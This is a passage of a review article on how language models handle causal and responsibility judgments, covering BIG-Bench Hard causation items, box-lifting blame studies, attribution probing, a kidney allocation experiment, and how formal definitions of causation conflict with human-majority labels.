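| An actual cause but not sufficient | Yes if it broke a norm or someone intended it; otherwise only if its place in the order gives it the most responsibility |

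In one story, Janet's job is to oil a factory's machines, and she forgets one. Kate works in human resources and has no duty to oil anything, but she notices the omission and does nothing. The machine breaks down. The label for this story is that Kate's inaction was a cause. The rules lead to the same answer, because oiling by Kate would have prevented the breakdown and she chose not to do it.

The "came first" rule is a shortcut for handling preemption. It works in running case 1, where agent A acts before agent B, but the first process to start is not always the one that produces the outcome. In another BIG-Bench Hard story, a man drinks a slow poison and then dies when a rival pushes his car into a ravine. If the model marked both attacks as sufficient, the rule would wrongly select the poisoning as the cause.

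Zhang and colleagues also built a larger benchmark. They kept 133 of the 187 stories, wrote 30 new questions about other events in them, and had GPT-4o rewrite most of the resulting items in six new settings each, for a total of 1,093. The table shows the percentage of items each of four models answered correctly as the researchers added each stage.

| Model | Direct answer | Stage 1 | Stages 1 and 2 | All three stages |
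|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.8 | 62.3 | 64.3 | 71.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7 | 58.8 | 60.9 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 58.7 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1 | 58.3 | 58.9 | 69.7 |

For these models, most of the improvement came from the fixed rules. Working out which events were necessary or abnormal made little difference when the model then had to draw a conclusion without those rules.

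The larger benchmark favours the method, however. Zhang and colleagues checked the rewritten items by confirming that their own rules gave the labelled answer for every item when given the correct factors. A model that identified the factors perfectly would therefore score close to 100% on those items. Since the rewritten items keep the factors and answers of the originals, the rules must also fit most of the original stories. This weakens the evidence from BIG-Bench Hard itself, where the method raised GPT-4's score on the causation questions from 62.5% to 74.6%.

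People do not score highly on these tests either. The average person scored 69.6% on BIG-Bench Hard, and four people who tried 100 items from the larger benchmark averaged 65.75%. A label records only the majority's answer, even if the majority was 51 to 49, so many people disagree with some labels. A model that scores above the human average is good at predicting the majority's answer, but it is not necessarily better at finding causes.

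*Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally* (Sarhan, Hegelich and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on the task, and their direct answers were between 49.2% and 61.5% accurate. Qwen2.5-3b scored lowest. It answered "yes" to only 9.3% of the questions labelled "yes" and answered "no" to nearly everything, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how it judges causes.

### Credit for force or for effort

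Responsibility ratings can hide a similar difference. In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues had three OpenAI models rate how much blame or credit each of two game show contestants deserved in 55 scenarios where the pair tried to lift a box. Each contestant's force is their strength, from 1 to 10, multiplied by the percentage of effort they put in. They succeed if their combined force is at least the weight of the box.

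The researchers compared the ratings with seven simple formulas from earlier work on people. Suppose the box weighs 9. Contestant A has a strength of 8 and puts in 50% effort, while B has a strength of 5 and puts in 80%. Each exerts a force of 4, so they fail. On a scale from 0 to 1, the formulas give this blame:

| Formula | What it considers | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | How much force the contestant exerted | 0.60 | 0.60 |
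| Strength | How strong the contestant is | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Effort | How hard the contestant tried | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Own alternatives | Whether trying harder would have lifted the box | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Partner's alternatives | Whether the partner could not have lifted it by trying harder | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Both alternatives | Average of the previous two | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| Ensemble | Average of effort and both alternatives | 0.68 | 0.17 |

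The 0.76 for A's own alternatives is the share of higher effort levels, from 51% to 100%, at which the pair would have succeeded. For B, only 100% would have been enough, which is one of 20 higher levels, or 0.05. These two formulas resemble a but-for test that considers many possible changes instead of one.

The ensemble formula fitted people's ratings best, with correlations of 0.92 for failures and 0.90 for successes. The force formula fitted the language models' ratings best. In the example, people would blame A much more than B because A was holding back, whereas the language models would tend to blame them equally.

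For successful lifts, GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.90 with people's, even though they still depended mainly on force. For failures, the correlation fell to 0.46 for GPT-4 and 0.20 for GPT-4o, and there was none for GPT-4o-mini. The informative scenarios were those where the formulas gave different results, such as when two contestants exerted equal force with unequal effort.

*Actual or counterfactual?*, a follow-up by Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, tested ten models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. Force again best explained the judgments of most models, and the models differed from people mainly when judging failures. Larger models came closer to people's judgments of failure, but the force formula still fitted most of them better than the ensemble did. The researchers suggest that models may be worse at working out how a failure could have become a success than how a success could have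 become a failure.

Whether rewarding force is a mistake depends on what the ratings are for. A manager who used such a model to assess staff would be unfair to a weaker worker who tried as hard as they could. An engineer comparing two software components may care only about how much each contributed, since it is unclear what effort would mean for a component.

### Responsibility without fault

Two studies from 2026 separate judgments that earlier tests often combined. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, October 2026) tests responsibility and blame separately, with 7,639 questions in Chinese and English. Some questions come from structured stories and others from accounts that people posted on Reddit. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings and lets a platoon leader choose which. Workers are cleaning one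 of the buildings. The general doesn't know this, but the platoon leader and the soldier who takes part in the strike do. The platoon leader chooses that building anyway. The model must rate each person's responsibility and blame as none, low, medium or high.

Two psychology experts labelled the questions, and the researchers dropped every question on which the two disagreed, so the scores measure agreement with those experts on relatively clear cases. Grok-4.3 did best of 32 models, matching the labels on 58.0% of questions. Most models were more accurate about responsibility than about blame, but in stories with several people, they were better at ranking the people by blame than by responsibility. They could often tell who deserved more blame even when they didn't match the labelled level of blame.

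Yu and colleagues also examined the internal activations of five small models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to detect five features of a story:

- whether the person acted deliberately
- whether they acted freely
- whether they knew or should have known the result
- whether they could have prevented it
- whether they had a duty to prevent it

Deliberate action and duty were the easiest to detect, with close to 90% accuracy in the three largest models tested. The researchers then changed the activations along the direction that represented each feature. Strengthening "deliberate" or "duty" tended to raise the models' ratings of responsibility and blame, and weakening them tended to lower both ratings, as theories of human judgment predict. The effects of the other three features varied more between models. These results are better evidence than a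 match between answers, because they show that the models' ratings depend partly on the same considerations as people's. But the models tested were all small, and larger ones may work differently.

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested how models use judgments of responsibility. In their scenario, patients A and B need the same kidney, and only B has a habit that harms the kidneys, such as heavy drinking. The researchers gave it to 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, and compared the answers with those from an earlier study of people.

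| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| B is responsible for the habit (1 to 5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| Deciding by B's habit would be unfair (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Gave the kidney to A | 67.6% | 9.4% with extended reasoning, 24.7% without |

Models and people agreed almost exactly on how responsible B was for the habit. But models were less likely than people to say it was B's own fault that B didn't get the kidney, and most models chose between the patients at random. When models with extended reasoning rated B as highly responsible and still chose at random, they usually acknowledged that responsibility in their written reasoning, then rejected it as an unfair basis for the decision.

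Models also assigned B much less responsibility and fault when B had no access to information about the risk, while people's ratings barely changed. The models' judgments are closer than people's to the formal definitions of blame, which depend on what an agent knew or should have known. Scoring models on their agreement with people would penalize them for this difference.

### What counts as a correct answer

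The causation questions in BIG-Bench Hard, available on Hugging Face, begin by asking how "a typical person" would answer. The task description reproduced in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) has similar wording. The correct answer is therefore the one a typical person would give, which may conflict with a formal definition of causation.

In one story, a machine short-circuits only if a black wire and a red wire both touch the battery. The black wire is supposed to touch it and the red wire is not. One day both wires touch it, and the machine short-circuits. The labelled answer to whether the black wire caused the short circuit is "no", although the short circuit would not have happened without it. The table compares this label with three others and with the formal tests.

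| Event | Label | But-for | Modified HP | NESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The black wire touches the battery as it should, and both wires are needed | No | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| A customer makes an unusual coffee order, and any one of three orders makes the shop profitable | No | Not a cause | Part of a cause | Cause |
| A guitarist leaves a mixer on, and another setting is also enough for the sound | Yes | Not a cause | Part of a cause | Cause |
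| A boat owner moves the motor into a locked position, and the gear setting is also enough to start it | No | Not a cause | Part of a cause | Cause |

The guitar and boat cases have the same equation and the same actual values as the two reviewers in running case 2. A definition that uses only the equation and the values must give both cases the same answer, so it will get one of the labels wrong. The labels still fit the finding by Icard and colleagues that normal events seem stronger causes when any one event is enough to produce the outcome, since leaving a mixer alone probably seems more normal than moving a motor.

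Yes-or-no labels also leave out much of what the experiments found. In one question, a single person is enough to set off the motion detector, and Billy has been told to stay away. He is labeled as a cause of it going off, but the label doesn't show that breaking the rule lowered his causal rating.

*Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) lists the same 187 stories as a test of Halpern's actual causality, but at least one label conflicts with his theory. A model that applied his modified definition to the black wire would answer "yes" and be marked wrong. Adding a normality ranking to the definition would fix this example, because a world in which the black wire doesn't touch the battery is less normal than the actual one.

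Matching people's judgments is a reasonable target for a model that has to predict how a jury or a customer will react, or explain an event in words that people will not misunderstand. Because "cause" is an ordinary word, how people use it is good evidence of what it means. But the model will also learn people's mistakes. For example, a model trained to match the ratings in Güver and Kneer's first experiment would learn to rate someone as more of a cause of a fire because of a missing green cap.

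Reasoning correctly about general causation can also mean judging differently from people. If either of two independent causes could have produced an effect, learning that one was present makes the other less likely. People tend to lower their estimate of the other cause too little, and to treat independent causes as if they were connected. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) reports that most of the language models tested avoided both errors.

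Formal scoring suits a model that has to diagnose a failure, because anyone can check the answer by calculation and the answer doesn't depend on who took part in a survey. Researchers can also generate new questions without running new experiments. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 76.3% on generated questions with computable answers, though many of them concern general causation. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) uses Pearl's theory to decide which causal claims in its benchmark are valid, including some about preemption. However, the formal definitions disagree, as the table shows, and their answers depend on which variables the causal model of the case includes. A test designer therefore has to specify the definition and the equations before calling an answer wrong.

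*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the older task with one that partly separates the two targets. One group of questions uses stories from *MoCa*, and the other asks about necessary and sufficient causes. For example, someone adds liquid to a tank drop by drop until it overflows, and the model must say whether the last drop was a necessary cause. A model could do well on one group and badly on the other, so a combined score would again be hard to interpret.

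An evaluator can also ask the model which test it is applying. If someone asks whether the second reviewer in running case 2 caused the faulty merge, "no" is correct under the but-for test, "yes" under NESS, and "partly" under the modified Halpern–Pearl version. A bare "no" could come from a correct use of the but-for test or from a misunderstanding of the story. If the model also gives its equation and names its test, the evaluator can check separately whether it understood the case and whether its answer follows. Similarly, asking a model that reads logs for "the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run" is much clearer than asking it for "the cause".

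The main objection is that a model may name one test and use another. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in their own experiment, where GPT-4's final answers seemed to depend heavily on whether it had marked an event as necessary and too little on whether it had marked the event as an actual cause. An evaluator can check for this by changing the story so that the first reviewer rejects the faulty change but the second reviewer's approval is still enough to merge it. A model that uses the but-for test should then change its answer about the second reviewer from "no" to "yes", while a model that uses NESS should answer "yes" both times.
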